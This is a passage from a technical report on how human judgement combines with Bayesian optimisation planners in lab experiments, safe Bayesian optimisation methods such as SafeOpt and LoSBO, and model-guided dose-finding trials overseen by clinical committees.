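After 10 rounds, Duros and colleagues measured how well a model trained on each method's data predicted the outcomes of 989 experiments. Before the first round, accuracy was 66.5%.

| Who chose the 100 experiments | Runs | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Chemist and algorithm together | 3 | 75.6 ± 1.8% |
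| Algorithm alone | 2 | 71.8 ± 0.3% |
| Chemist alone | 2 | 66.3 ± 1.8% |

The chemists working alone ran 100 experiments without improving the model. One of them moved through the design space in small steps, much as the etching engineers did, and learned little about mixtures further away. Chemists don't always do this badly, though. In the group's earlier study of the same chemical system, they reached an accuracy of 77.1%, compared with 68.1% for random selection.

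The teams' lead over the algorithm amounts to about 38 more correct predictions out of 989. With two or three runs per method, one unusual chemist could have produced much of that lead. Duros and colleagues also didn't test a computer that picked 10 of the 20 at random, a control also missing from the short-list study. Because every method used 100 experiments, the results show which method collected more useful data, but not which would have been faster or cheaper.

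### Helping by giving false answers

In the studies above, the planner received honest measurements. In *Human Strategic Steering Improves Performance of Interactive Optimization*, Colella, Daee and colleagues (2020) instead let people report whatever they liked. Twenty-one participants had to help the planner find the peak of a curve. They saw the curve on a screen, along with the planner's prediction and uncertainty. The planner, which had no access to the curve, picked a point and prompted them for its height.

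Participants often gave answers far from the truth, and their searches reached higher points, and got there faster, than the same planner did with truthful answers. Only two of the 21 participants did worse than the planner, and one of them said they had not understood the task.

The trick works because a surrogate model uses each result to predict the results at nearby settings. In the temperature example from the start of the report, a yield of 70% at 80 °C led the model to predict 62 ± 8% at 90 °C. A chemist who suspected that the best temperature was higher could have reported a yield of 90% instead. The model would then have predicted 73 ± 8% at 90 °C, and the planner would have been more likely to look there. Moderate exaggeration seemed to work best. People were much worse at steering the planner in a small pilot that didn't show them its predictions.

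However, the participants could see the answer, which a chemist using a planner can't. Colella and colleagues show that people will manipulate a planner they understand, and that this helps when they are right. A laboratory still has good reason to forbid it, because the false yield stays in the record and can mislead anyone who later uses the data. Methods such as πBO and CoExBO let a chemist tell the planner the same hunch without falsifying the results.

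### A person who learns from the planner

In the etching study, the person worked first and the computer last, but a study from August 2026 reversed the order. Wakabayashi, Ogawa and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable self-driving sputtering epitaxy reveals human-usable growth rules for β-Ga2O3 films*, used a planner to grow thin films of gallium oxide, a semiconductor for power electronics. The planner adjusted temperature, radio-frequency power, argon flow and oxygen flow to minimize the Urbach energy, an optical measure of disorder in the film. It reached 182 meV in the 56th of 66 runs. The best value previously reported for films made by this growth technique was 280 meV.

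Wakabayashi and colleagues then fitted a random forest to the 66 results to see what the planner had found. The effects of the four settings mostly just added up, except that the best oxygen flow depended somewhat on temperature. This suggested a rule that a person could follow without a planner:

1. Find the best temperature while keeping the other settings fixed.
2. Do the same for power, then argon, then oxygen, keeping each earlier setting at its best value.
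3. Adjust temperature and oxygen together within a narrow range.

An experimenter following the rule reached 183 meV after 58 runs. This was effectively equal to the planner's best result, since repeating the planner's recipe gave 184 meV. The final step reached 182 meV or lower after 65 runs and 163 meV after 85.

The planner stopped at 66 runs and might also have improved with 19 more, so the last figure doesn't show that the person outperformed it. The person also started with a rule that came from the planner's data. It is hard to know how much that rule contributed without a comparison to an experimenter who lacked it, since many engineers already change one setting at a time. That approach stalled near the target in the etching game, where engineers struggled to satisfy six requirements at once, but it suits a process with one objective and mostly independent settings.

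Wakabayashi and colleagues also compared working time. Their automated system completes 7 or 8 runs a day, so the planner took about 8 working days to reach 182 meV. A person working by hand at about 3 runs a day would need about 22 days. Most of that gain comes from the equipment, since the planner's 56 runs would have taken about 19 days at 3 runs a day.

### When human input pays

Human input saves the most when good experiments are rare, each run is expensive and somebody already knows roughly where to look. The etching game met all three conditions. In the chemists' game, the design space was small and already contained sensible options, and expert starting points brought almost no lasting benefit. Experts are a poor guide to unfamiliar materials, as the battery study showed. Once a campaign reaches a promising region, an algorithm is usually better at fine-tuning, unless the settings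 act so independently that a person can adjust them one by one.

A person can also contribute information that the objective leaves out. In *Human-AI Collaborative Autonomous Experimentation With Proxy Modeling for Comparative Observation* (2026), an expert compares microscope images and spectra, and a Bradley–Terry model learns to make similar comparisons, which a person checks periodically. The researchers report finding better optima this way than with a purely numerical objective. But if "better" means closer to what the expert wanted, a search guided by the expert's preferences has an obvious advantage. The researchers also have not yet connected the method directly to a microscope.

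Human help at the start may become less useful as planning algorithms incorporate more domain knowledge. The algorithms in the etching game had no built-in knowledge of plasma, and Kanarik and colleagues expected that adding it would allow earlier handovers. The pretrained network in the fusion study is an example of this approach, though so far only in simulation. The etching game's costs excluded the engineers' time, so a laboratory would have to subtract salaries and waiting time from any saving.

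None of these comparisons measures safety. A bad recipe in the etching game cost $1,000 and could not damage a chamber, and the chemists' game used recorded yields from reactions that had already been run. A planner could win either game while proposing experiments that no laboratory should attempt. The cheapest arrangement in the etching game also removed the engineer from every decision after point C. That makes sense if the engineer is only an adviser, because the engineer's suggestions no longer saved more than they cost. But the later recipes were unfamiliar and changed many settings at once, and in a real plant somebody would still need the authority to refuse them.

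## How are dangerous experiments kept out of the search?

The simplest way to keep a dangerous experiment out of a campaign is to delete it from the design space before the planner starts. This works for any limit that people can check without running the experiment. A chemist who knows a solvent's flash point can remove every open-vessel recipe that runs above it, and a neurologist can remove electrical settings that exceed a known limit on charge density. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, call such limits known constraints. The planner doesn't have to learn them, because it only searches the experiments that remain.

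With an unknown constraint, only an experiment can show whether a setting breaks the limit. A chemist may know that a reaction mixture must not get hotter than 120 °C, but not how hot it will get at a given feed rate, because that depends on how quickly the reaction releases heat. The chemist can't rule out the hazardous feed rates in advance, so the planner has to find where they begin without running any of them.

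### Why an ordinary planner proposes hazardous experiments

An ordinary planner scores experiments higher when their outcomes are more uncertain, and the most uncertain experiments may also be the most dangerous. In the temperature example from the start of the report, the chemists expected a yield of 50 ± 10% at every temperature before the first run. Suppose they have since measured 80 °C several times, so that the model predicts 70 ± 1% there, but have never tried 120 °C, where the prediction is still 50 ± 10%. With $\kappa=3$, the upper confidence bound is 73 at 80 °C and 80 at 120 °C, so the planner picks 120 °C despite the much lower predicted yield. It would do so even if the solvent boiled at 110 °C, because the score depends only on the predicted yield and its uncertainty.

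Planners are often pulled most strongly toward the edges of the design space, where a setting has tested neighbours on one side only. In a laboratory, the hottest and most concentrated recipes are also at the edges. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* (Dastin-van Rijn and Widge, 2025) reports this effect in simulations of brain stimulation, in which the planner adjusted the strength and duration of electrical pulses to get the best response from a simulated patient. When stimulation had a small effect compared with the noise, standard planners ran too many trials at the boundary and often missed the best setting. In the noisiest case, the upper confidence bound did no better than picking settings at random.

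The planner had the true safety limit from the start, so no simulated patient could come to harm. The same behaviour would be dangerous with a real patient whose limit is unknown. Dastin-van Rijn and Widge note that slightly too much current in the wrong place can start a seizure. They recommend a modified surrogate model that avoids the boundary. This model made the search much more reliable, but it doesn't identify where stimulation becomes harmful.

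### Discouraging a breach or ruling it out

Constrained Bayesian optimisation fits a second model to the quantity that has a limit and uses it to adjust each experiment's score. A common version multiplies expected improvement by the probability that the experiment stays within the limit. When the best yield so far was 72%, the expected improvement was 0.17 points for condition A and 0.28 for B. If the model gives A a 99% chance of staying within the limit and B only 70%, the adjusted scores are 0.17 and 0.20. The planner therefore selects B, despite its 30% chance of breaching the limit.

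Stenger and colleagues point out that constrained optimisation requires only the final recommendation to respect the limit. Earlier experiments may breach it, which is reasonable if a breach only wastes a run, as when the limit concerns product purity.

Other methods handle runs that fail outright, including runs that an operator aborts because something looks dangerous. The planner records each failure and learns to avoid similar settings, but it needs some failures to learn from. An operator's decision to halt a run has a lasting effect on the search, unlike a refusal in the simple override arrangement.

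Safe Bayesian optimisation sets a stricter requirement, which is that every experiment in the campaign must respect the limit, at least with high probability.

### SafeOpt step by step

The best-known method of this kind is SafeOpt, which Sui and co-workers published in 2015. They defined safety as keeping the objective itself, such as a patient's comfort, from falling below a minimum. *Bayesian Optimization with Safety Constraints* (Berkenkamp, Krause and Schoellig, 2016) extended the method to any number of limits on other quantities.

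Let $g(x)$ be the safety margin at setting $x$, meaning the distance between the measured quantity and its limit. The margin is negative if the experiment breaks the limit. With one limit, the method works as follows:

1. People supply at least one experiment that they know to be safe. It may come from a simulation or from past practice, and it can perform poorly.
2. The program fits one Gaussian process to the objective and another to the margin. For each, it computes a lower bound $\ell(x)=\mu(x)-\beta\sigma(x)$ and an upper bound $u(x)=\mu(x)+\beta\sigma(x)$.
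3. It enlarges the safe set. A new experiment $x'$ joins if some experiment $x$ already in the set satisfies
$$\ell_g(x)-L\,d(x,x')\ge 0,$$
where $d$ is the distance between the two settings and $L$ is the slope bound, the most that the margin can change per unit of distance.
4. Within the safe set, it marks the experiments that could be optimal. These are the ones whose upper bound for the objective is at least as high as the best lower bound in the set. (COBOL's plausibility test makes the same comparison.)
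5. It also marks the experiments that could enlarge the safe set. An experiment qualifies if it would certify at least one new setting should its margin turn out to be as large as its upper bound.
6. The laboratory runs the marked experiment with the widest gap between its bounds, and the program returns to step 2 with the new results.

SafeOpt still favours uncertain candidates, but only within the safe set. Berkenkamp and colleagues explain that the most uncertain candidates usually lie on the edge of that set, so the early rounds mostly expand it. An overseer should therefore expect SafeOpt to propose experiments closer and closer to the limit when it is working correctly.

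### How one reading certifies ten steps

Suppose the planner controls the feed rate of the reaction in steps of 1 mL per minute, and the thermometer is exact. At 5 mL per minute the mixture peaks at 100 °C, which is 20 °C below the limit. The chemists are sure that each extra step raises the peak by at most 2 °C. Ten more steps can add at most 20 °C, so the chemists can conclude from this one run that every rate up to 15 mL per minute is safe.

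If the mixture peaks at 112 °C at that rate, the next four steps, up to 19 mL per minute, are certain to be safe because the peak is still 8 °C below the limit. If it peaks at 118 °C, only one more step is certain to be safe. The safe set grows more slowly as readings approach the limit.

The calculation depends on the slope bound. If each step adds 3 °C, the run at 15 mL per minute peaks at 130 °C, even though the program certified it as safe. The first run would not reveal the mistake, because one reading contains no information about slope.

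When the thermometer is noisy, SafeOpt uses an upper confidence bound instead of the reading. If the model predicts a peak of 100 ± 1 °C at the starting rate and $\beta$ is 2, the program assumes a peak of 100 + 2 × 1 = 102 °C and certifies nine steps as safe instead of ten.

### What the guarantee assumes

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every experiment in the campaign stays within every limit. The laboratory chooses $\delta$. If it chooses 0.01, up to one campaign in a hundred may breach a limit even if all the assumptions hold. That risk may be acceptable for a cheap drone, but not for a reactor that could explode.

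SafeOpt also comes with a proof that its search eventually gets within a chosen tolerance of the best experiment it can safely reach from the starting point. It will never find a better recipe that can only be reached by crossing a hazardous range.

Both results assume that:

- the starting experiments are safe;
- the slope bound is at least as large as the true slope;
- measurement errors are random, with a known scale, and extreme errors are rare;
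- the true functions fit the kernel, and their norm is no larger than a known number $B$.

The norm (in full, the reproducing kernel Hilbert space norm) is a single number that grows with the height of a function's peaks and with how rapidly it fluctuates, as measured by the kernel. It matters because it determines how wide the confidence bounds must be. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, give a valid formula that a computer can evaluate:

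$$\beta_t=B+\frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{2\ln\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\det\left(I+\frac{1}{\lambda}K_t\right)\right)}.$$

Here $R$ is the scale of the noise, $\lambda$ is the noise variance that the model assumes, and $K_t$ is the table of kernel values between past experiments. The first term doesn't shrink as data arrive, so for a function with a norm of 10, $\beta$ is above 10 in every round.

### How practice voids the guarantee

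As far as Fiedler and colleagues could tell, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants replaced the valid $\beta$ with a rule of thumb, usually a constant of 2, 3 or 4. Berkenkamp and colleagues, who used 2 in their own experiments, say that a constant roughly limits the chance of failure in each round rather than over the whole campaign. For example, if each round has an independent 1% chance of failure, a campaign of 30 rounds has a 26% chance of at least one failure.

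Fiedler and colleagues tested the constant 2 on 100 random functions, with 10,000 sets of noisy measurements for each. On average, the true function fell outside the confidence bounds at one or more points in 27% of the sets, though the rate varied greatly between functions. This doesn't always lead to an unsafe experiment, so they also ran SafeOpt 10,000 times on one function. It tried at least one unsafe setting in 2,862 of those runs.

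A laboratory can't tune $\beta$ by trial and error, because each breach may be the accident it wanted to prevent. It can't easily compute the right value either. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, conclude that engineers currently have no reliable way to derive a limit on the norm from what they know about a process. A chemist may know how much an extra millilitre per minute could heat the mixture, but not the norm of the temperature function.

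Guessing a large norm as a precaution can stop the search. In the feed-rate example, the model predicted 100 ± 1 °C at the starting rate. With $\beta=10$, the program has to plan for 110 °C and certifies five steps, but with $\beta=20$ it has to plan for 120 °C and certifies none.

Wrong kernel settings can also cause breaches, because the proofs rely on those settings being fixed and correct. Stenger and colleagues cite a study in which wrong settings led to safety violations. They add that many researchers now fix the settings beforehand, although it is often unclear how to choose them for an unexplored process. In their 2026 review, they also find that most practical applications still use a constant $\beta$, which they think often voids the guarantee but may still produce usefully cautious behaviour.

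### Real-β-SafeOpt and LoSBO

Fiedler and colleagues propose two repairs. One, Real-β-SafeOpt, replaces the constant that SafeOpt uses for $\beta$ with the valid formula. This restores the guarantee but still requires the norm.

LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation) removes the Gaussian process from the safety decision. If a run at $x$ gives a measured margin $y$, and no measurement can be wrong by more than $E$, a new experiment $x'$ joins the safe set when

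$$y-E-L\,d(x,x')\ge 0.$$

If the thermometer is never off by more than 2 °C, a reading of 100 °C certifies nine steps. The Gaussian process still helps choose which certified experiment to run, so a poor model or a badly chosen $\beta$ can waste runs but can't make them unsafe. The guarantee is certain, not just probable, if $L$ and $E$ are right.

The tradeoff is that LoSBO comes without a proof that it will find the best experiment it can reach. Fiedler and colleagues suspect it would fail on some contrived problems, although they saw no such failure in their tests.

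The comparison used 100 artificial functions with a norm of 10. Each method ran 10,000 campaigns of 20 rounds on each function. Final performance is the recommended setting's height above the safety limit, as a share of the best possible height.

| Method | Campaigns with a breach | Same, on the worst function | Searches that never started | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, β = 2 | 3.95% | 28.6% | 1.9% | 89% |
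| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too low (2.5) | 0.86% | 13.4% | 3.2% | 89% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, correct norm (10) | 0 | 0 | 30.4% | 82% |
| Real-β-SafeOpt, norm set too high (20) | 0 | 0 | 68.3% | 77% |
| LoSBO | 0 | 0 | 0.02% | 91% |

Even with the correct norm, Real-β-SafeOpt failed to start in almost a third of campaigns. A researcher who doesn't know the norm would be tempted to lower the assumed value until the search begins, which would allow safety breaches again.

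LoSBO's result looks much better, but it relied on information that no laboratory has. Fiedler and colleagues set the slope bound by computing the steepest slope of the true function and adding 10%. The proof already guarantees zero breaches when the slope bound and noise limit are correct. The comparison doesn't test how LoSBO behaves when people underestimate the slope.

LoSBO has the advantage that specialists can at least discuss its assumptions. They might derive a slope bound from physics or a detailed simulation, and they can check a thermometer's error directly. They can't safely estimate the slope bound by running experiments across the design space, because they would need to know beforehand that those experiments were safe.

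SafeOpt and LoSBO also become impractical with more than about three variables, because they check every point on a grid. With 20 levels per variable, three variables make a grid of 8,000 points and eight make one of 25.6 billion. Fiedler and colleagues offer a variant, LoS-GP-UCB, that keeps LoSBO's safety rule but searches the region certified as safe without a grid.

### Drones, brain stimulation and chemical reactors

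Berkenkamp and colleagues tested their extended SafeOpt on a small four-rotor drone, tuning two settings of the software that moves the drone to a new position. They started with settings that made the drone fly badly but stably. They deliberately kept settings in the design space that would certainly cause a crash, though they note that in practice one would remove these beforehand. In 30 flights, the program found a much better controller without trying an unsafe one.

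With a different controller, the researchers first limited only the tracking error, which is how far the drone strayed from its intended position. The program tried increasingly aggressive settings, which reduced the error but amplified measurement noise, and the drone crashed. They then also limited the drone's rotation speed to 0.5 radians per second. This stopped the search before it reached the dangerous settings, and performance still improved. The program later tuned the drone to fly in circles and raised its speed from 1 to 1.8 metres per second within the limits.

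All these flights used $\beta=2$ and no separate slope bound. They show that the cautious version can work on real hardware, but they don't confirm the formal guarantee. Stenger and colleagues list other uses on drones, rotating drives, a pendulum and a legged robot. They also list one application of the slope-based approach, to car steering.

Fiedler and colleagues also cite automated deep brain stimulation as a use of SafeOpt-type methods. Another study in that field, *Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement*, tested whether a planner can find a helpful dose, not whether it can safely learn where stimulation becomes harmful. The planner adjusted the strength of stimulation for six rats to shorten their reaction times, and it found an effective setting for each.

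Stenger and colleagues illustrate the problem with a reactor's temperature limit, but the hardware they review consists of robots and other controlled machines. Those results may not transfer to reactors, where the slope bound is more likely to fail. Reaction rates rise roughly exponentially with temperature, while cooling increases only about in proportion to it. Beyond some feed rate, the reaction can heat itself faster than the jacket cools it, and the peak temperature then jumps. A bound of 2 °C per step on the peak temperature that holds in mild conditions would fail near this jump, where the chemist needs it.

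Choices between ingredients are also difficult to make safe because there is no natural distance between, for example, ethanol and toluene. Unless someone defines one, a safe run in one solvent doesn't show that the other is safe. A cautious laboratory would supply a separate safe starting experiment for each solvent.

### What people still have to decide

The drone crashed because the researchers hadn't yet given SafeOpt a limit on rotation. SafeOpt had kept the tracking error within the limit they set. The same could happen in the reactor, where a feed rate of 12 mL per minute might keep the mixture below 120 °C and still release a toxic gas. Without a gas sensor and a limit on its reading, the program would classify 12 mL per minute as safe, and more temperature data would only increase the estimated probability that the rate is safe.

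Adding more safety limits helps, but each one needs a measurement and a model, and the search has to start from an experiment that satisfies all of them. People also have to think of each hazard first, because a mathematical guarantee can cover only the quantities they chose to measure.

They also have to decide where to set each limit. Because SafeOpt approaches the limit by design, setting it at the point where damage begins leaves no room for error in the assumptions. A somewhat lower limit reduces performance a little but gives people time to react. The methods in this section act only before a run starts, whereas an equipment interlock can shut off the heat during one.

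Because measurements are noisy, a safe run close to the limit can produce a reading above it. Fiedler and colleagues warn that such false alarms can trigger costly emergency stops. They suggest setting $E$ to twice the largest possible error, so that no certified run can give a reading above the limit. In the feed-rate example, the first reading would then certify eight steps instead of nine.

The safe starting point needs review whenever conditions change. Berkenkamp and colleagues consider campaigns in which something outside the planner's control, such as a robot's battery level, affects safety. If no setting is known to be safe under the new conditions, they suggest that the program stop and ask an expert. This rule depends on the evidence about safety, unlike COBOL's rule for consulting the expert. It works only for changes that the program can measure.

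### A learned limit compared with a veto

A safety limit learned from data applies the same rule to every proposal, including those the planner makes at night, and becomes more precise as data arrive. It can also allow unfamiliar experiments that a nervous overseer would refuse. A person can veto an experiment without a sensor, a slope bound or any numerical estimate. For example, a technician who smells solvent can stop the next run before anyone knows what is leaking.

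The two also respond differently to change. In the original SafeOpt and in LoSBO, an experiment that enters the safe set never leaves it. If the reactor's cooling pipe slowly clogs, a feed rate that was safe in the first week may heat the reactor above 120 °C in the fourth, but it stays in the safe set. The simplified version that Berkenkamp and colleagues used on the drone recalculates the safe set each round, so new readings can remove an experiment. Even then, readings taken when the pipe was clean still lower the predicted temperature. An overseer who knows about the clog can veto the higher rates at once.

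Laboratories can use both modelled safety limits and human vetoes. Dose-finding trials in patients, for example, combine a modelled overdose limit with doctors' decisions. Removing vetoed experiments before each round doesn't weaken the safety guarantee, because the remaining experiments still meet the same safety test, but it may prevent the search from reaching better recipes.

Adding an experiment to the safe set on a person's word is riskier than removing one. If the chemist wrongly insists that an experiment at 25 mL per minute is safe, the laboratory may run it, and SafeOpt may rely on it to certify other experiments as safe. Software can therefore let any overseer remove experiments immediately, but it should require evidence, and preferably a second person's agreement, before anyone adds one.

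## How do dose-finding trials combine a Bayesian model with human decisions?

Since the 1990s, some cancer researchers have used a model to recommend the next experiment and a committee to decide whether to run it. The experiment is part of a phase I trial, in which doctors give a new drug to a small number of patients to find the maximum tolerated dose. *How to design a dose-finding study using the continual reassessment method* (Wheeler, Mander and colleagues, 2019) defines this as the dose at which a chosen share of patients, often between 20% and 35%, has a dose-limiting toxicity (a medically unacceptable side effect).

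A phase I trial therefore plans for some harm, whereas SafeOpt tries never to cross its limit. Too low a dose is also a failure, because the patient gets a treatment that is unlikely to work. *Experimental designs for phase I and phase I/II dose-finding studies* gives the aim as treating as few patients as possible at doses that are too low or too high. This resembles minimising cumulative regret, because every patient's dose counts towards the total.

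The traditional method is a fixed rule called the 3 + 3 design. Three patients get a dose, and if none has a dose-limiting toxicity, the next three get the next dose up. If one does, three more patients get the same dose. Once two patients at a dose have had such a toxicity, the trial ends and the dose below is recommended. The rule ignores results from all other doses and has no target toxicity rate, so the dose it selects may be far more or less toxic than the doctors would have chosen.

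### The continual reassessment method

The continual reassessment method, first published in 1990, replaces the fixed rule with a model of how toxicity rises with dose:

1. Clinicians choose the doses, typically four to eight, and the target probability of toxicity.
2. They estimate the probability of toxicity at each dose. Statisticians call this list of estimates the skeleton.
3. Statisticians choose a curve that rises with dose and fits the skeleton, and put a prior on the parameter that controls its shape.
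4. One to three patients receive the starting dose.
5. The program updates the curve with their results by Bayes' theorem.
6. It recommends the dose whose estimated probability of toxicity is closest to the target. A more cautious version considers only doses at or below the target.
7. The next patients receive a dose, and the cycle repeats until the trial reaches its maximum size or a stopping rule applies.

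One common curve raises each skeleton value $s_i$ to a power:

$$p_i=s_i^{\,a},\qquad a=e^{\beta}.$$

If $a$ is 1, the drug is as toxic as the clinicians expected. The smaller $a$ is, the more toxic every dose is.

### One update worked by hand

Suppose a trial has doses of 10, 20, 40 and 80 mg, a skeleton of 5%, 10%, 20% and 35%, and a target of 25%. A real model allows a continuous range of curves, but three are enough to show the arithmetic. The statisticians assign probabilities of 25% to $a=0.5$, 50% to $a=1$ and 25% to $a=2$.

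The first three patients receive 20 mg. Under the three curves, the chance of toxicity at that dose is 32%, 10% and 1%, so the chance that all three patients avoid it is 32%, 73% and 97%. If they all avoid it, Bayes' theorem changes the probabilities of the curves from 25%, 50% and 25% to 12%, 53% and 35%. If one of the three has a toxicity, the probabilities become 46%, 51% and 3%.

Averaging the curves gives an estimated risk for each dose. The table also shows the chance that the true risk is above 33%, this trial's threshold for an overdose.

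| Dose | Estimated toxicity at the start | After 0 of 3 toxicities | Chance of overdose | After 1 of 3 toxicities | Chance of overdose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 mg | 8% | 5% | 0% | 13% | 0% |
| 20 mg | 13% | 9% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| 40 mg | 22% | 17% | 12% | 31% | 46% |
| 80 mg | 35% | 30% | 65% | 45% | 97% |

After one toxicity, the method recommends 20 mg again, because 20% is slightly closer to the 25% target than 31% is. After no toxicities, it recommends 80 mg, because 30% is closer to the target than 17% is. That would quadruple the dose based on three patients, before anyone has tried 40 mg.

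### Caps on the probability of overdose

Escalation with overdose control, which dates from 1998, was designed to prevent such jumps. *Dose Finding with Escalation with Overdose Control (EWOC) in Cancer Clinical Trials* (Tighiouart and Rogatko, 2010) reviews the method. In its basic form, it picks the highest dose whose probability of exceeding the maximum tolerated dose stays within a cap, such as 25%. In the worked trial, the method rules out 80 mg after three good results and selects 40 mg.

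Later versions often apply the cap to a separate overdose threshold, somewhat above the target, which can change the decision. After one toxicity in three patients, there is a 46% chance that the toxicity rate at 20 mg exceeds the 25% target, so the basic form would drop the dose to 10 mg. In this simplified model, the rate at 20 mg has no chance of exceeding 33%, so a trial with that threshold could repeat 20 mg.

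The Bayesian logistic regression model, which Neuenschwander, Branson and Gsponer proposed in 2008, often comes with a cap of this kind. It gives the curve two adjustable parameters instead of one:

$$\log\frac{\pi(d)}{1-\pi(d)}=\log\alpha+\beta\log\frac{d}{d^{*}}.$$

Here $\pi(d)$ is the probability of toxicity at dose $d$, and $d^{*}$ is a reference dose. The parameter $\alpha$ sets the odds of toxicity at the reference dose, and $\beta$ sets how steeply the risk rises with dose. In a tutorial by the drug company Novartis, a toxicity risk below 16% counts as an underdose, 16% to 33% as the target range, and anything higher as an overdose. The probability that a dose is an overdose is capped at 25%.

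In the tutorial's example, 16 patients had no toxicity at doses from 1 to 10, and then both patients given a dose of 25 had one. The model's estimated chance of overdose is 4% at a dose of 10, 55% at 25 and 85% at 50, so only the dose of 10 is under the cap. A rule that instead picked the dose closest to a 33% toxicity target would give the next patients 25, even though it had harmed both people who took it. The model's average estimate of toxicity at 25 is only 38%, because the earlier patients and the prior pull it down.

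Caution can make a model less accurate at finding the correct dose. In the simulations in *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, the capped logistic model often stopped escalating early and selected the correct dose less often than most of the alternatives, especially when the lowest dose was correct.

The cap also depends on the curve being roughly right, which is harder to get when patients take two drugs at once. In *A comparison of model-free phase I dose escalation designs*, the logistic model assigned the most patients to overly toxic combinations, and under one prior it assigned a second group to a combination that had already harmed two of three patients. In an extreme example from *A Novel Method for Inserting Dose Levels Mid‐Trial* (2026), none of 12 patients has a toxic response at the lowest combination, but 8 or 9 of 12 do when either drug is raised one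 step. The fitted curve can't rise that sharply, so it greatly overestimates the risk of the lowest combination and underestimates the risk of the other two.

### What the protocol settles in advance

People exercise much of their control over a dose-finding trial before the first patient enrols. *Practical recommendations for implementing a Bayesian adaptive phase I design* (Ewings, Saunders and colleagues, 2022) describes the design of a trial of the antiviral molnupiravir for COVID-19, part of the British AGILE programme. Symptoms of the disease were easy to confuse with side effects, so each group of six included two patients on standard care for comparison. The clinicians first set a target of 20 percentage points more toxicity than under standard care and an upper limit of 30. A dose was eligible if the chance that it exceeded that limit was below 25%. The statisticians then tuned the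 rest of the model.

They tuned it by simulating trials under different assumptions about the drug. The final design picked the correct dose out of four in 50% to 66% of simulated trials, depending on where the right dose lay. *Phase I oncology trials incorporating patient choice of dose* reports a similar success rate, about 45% with six doses, for the first scenario in the original 1990 paper. These results are respectable for such small trials, but a well-designed model still often recommends the wrong dose.

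Ewings and colleagues also simulated a drug that was far too toxic at every dose. The design stopped the trial early in 70% of those simulations, which the team accepted given the planned size of 30 patients. The simulations left out the doctors, who would presumably have stopped many of the remaining trials after seeing how ill their patients were.

Clinicians can also check the model's behaviour case by case. If patients join in threes, each group has four possible outcomes, from no toxicities to three, so three groups can produce only 64 sequences. Statisticians can list the dose the model would recommend after each sequence, and clinicians can object to any recommendation they dislike before the design is final. Wheeler and colleagues recommend giving the simulation report to the research ethics committee, and some regulators also require it.

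The protocol then adds fixed rules that override the model:

- Many trials forbid skipping an untested dose. In an example from *A web tool for designing and conducting phase I trials*, two patients at the first level have no toxicity and the model points to the third level, but the program recommends the second.
- AGILE allowed skipping but never more than a doubling of the dose.
- The two-drug trial in *Practical implementation of the partial ordering continual reassessment method* forbade any increase in either drug after a toxicity in the current group, and allowed only one drug or the schedule to step up at a time.
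- A trial usually stops if even the lowest dose looks too toxic, for instance if there is at least a 90% chance that its risk exceeds the target.

None of these rules depends on the curve being accurate. They would have blocked the jump from 20 to 80 mg in the worked example even if the model had put the probability that 80 mg was safe at 100%.

### The dose-escalation meeting

After each group of patients, a committee of doctors and researchers decides what the next patients will receive. In the AGILE trial, the committee waited until the last member of the group had completed seven days of follow-up. Statisticians then updated the model and reported its recommended dose, with the estimated risk and uncertainty for every dose. A second statistician repeated the calculation with separately written code. The committee could raise the dose, lower it, repeat it or stop the trial, and it did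 not have to follow the model's recommendation.

The committee also has information that the model lacks. A standard model records only whether each patient had a dose-limiting toxicity. *Seamless monotherapy-combination phase I dose-escalation model-based design* describes meetings that also consider other safety data and the drug levels in patients' blood. If three patients narrowly avoid a dose-limiting toxicity, the model records no dose-limiting toxicities, but the doctors may well refuse to raise the dose.

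Later and larger trials usually have an independent data monitoring committee, whose members have no part in running the trial. They review the results at set times and recommend that the sponsor continue, change or stop the trial. Dose-escalation committees are often less independent. Wheeler and colleagues say they include members of the trial's management group, and a statistician who helped design AGILE's model sat on its safety committee. Such members understand the model's output but may find it harder to question. An independent committee is better placed to challenge the model, although its formal role is only advisory.

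### When the committee departs from the model

Wheeler and colleagues describe a trial of semisynthetic homoharringtonine, a leukaemia drug. The target toxicity rate was 33%, and there were five dose levels, from 0.5 to 6 mg per square metre of body surface per day. The first three patients took 0.5 mg and had no toxicity. The model then recommended 6 mg, a twelvefold increase. Its curve had only one adjustable parameter, so good results at the lowest dose also reduced the estimated risk at every other dose.

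The investigators chose 3 mg instead of 6 mg, and one of three patients had a toxicity. They then gave 5 mg, as the model recommended, and settled on that dose after 4 of 12 patients had a toxicity. By the final estimates, three patients would have had 1.6 toxicities on average at 6 mg, compared with 0.5 at 3 mg, so refusing 6 mg probably spared someone a serious side effect. However, *A phase I dose-finding and pharmacokinetic study of subcutaneous semisynthetic homoharringtonine (ssHHT)* records that nobody took 6 mg, and the final estimate of its toxicity risk, 53%, is close to the 50% the investigators had guessed beforehand. Their choice of 3 mg wasn't strictly cautious either, since it skipped the untested 1 mg dose.

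People can also intervene by changing the data. In a trial of the cancer drug rViscumin, patient 11 had a dose-limiting toxicity at 4,000 ng/kg. After patient 26 had one at 4,800 ng/kg, the safety committee reviewed the earlier event and reclassified it as not dose-limiting because it had resolved the same day. The committee then raised the dose to 5,600 ng/kg, where the revised model estimated the risk at 21% against a target of 20%. The reason for the change was clinical and the change was reported openly, but reclassifying a result is more consequential than refusing a dose because it alters every later recommendation. The committee also made the change after seeing how the trial was going, so hindsight could have influenced the decision.

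We can't tell from two cases how often committees depart from the model, and an overall rate is hard to find. The program updates its curve from the doses patients took and what happened to them, so it doesn't matter to the update whether the model or the committee chose the dose. Ewings and colleagues confirm that the model can still be used after a committee overrules it, but warn that the trial's accuracy may no longer match the simulations. If a committee regularly chose lower doses than the model recommended, the trial would probably cause fewer toxicities and take longer to find the right dose.

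*Evaluation of Deviation From Planned Cohort Size and Operating Characteristics* tested a milder departure, in which a group has more or fewer patients than planned. This had little effect on the performance of the continual reassessment method. Performance varied slightly more when investigators changed the group size in response to toxicities than when they changed it for unrelated reasons. The study doesn't show what happens when a committee changes the dose.

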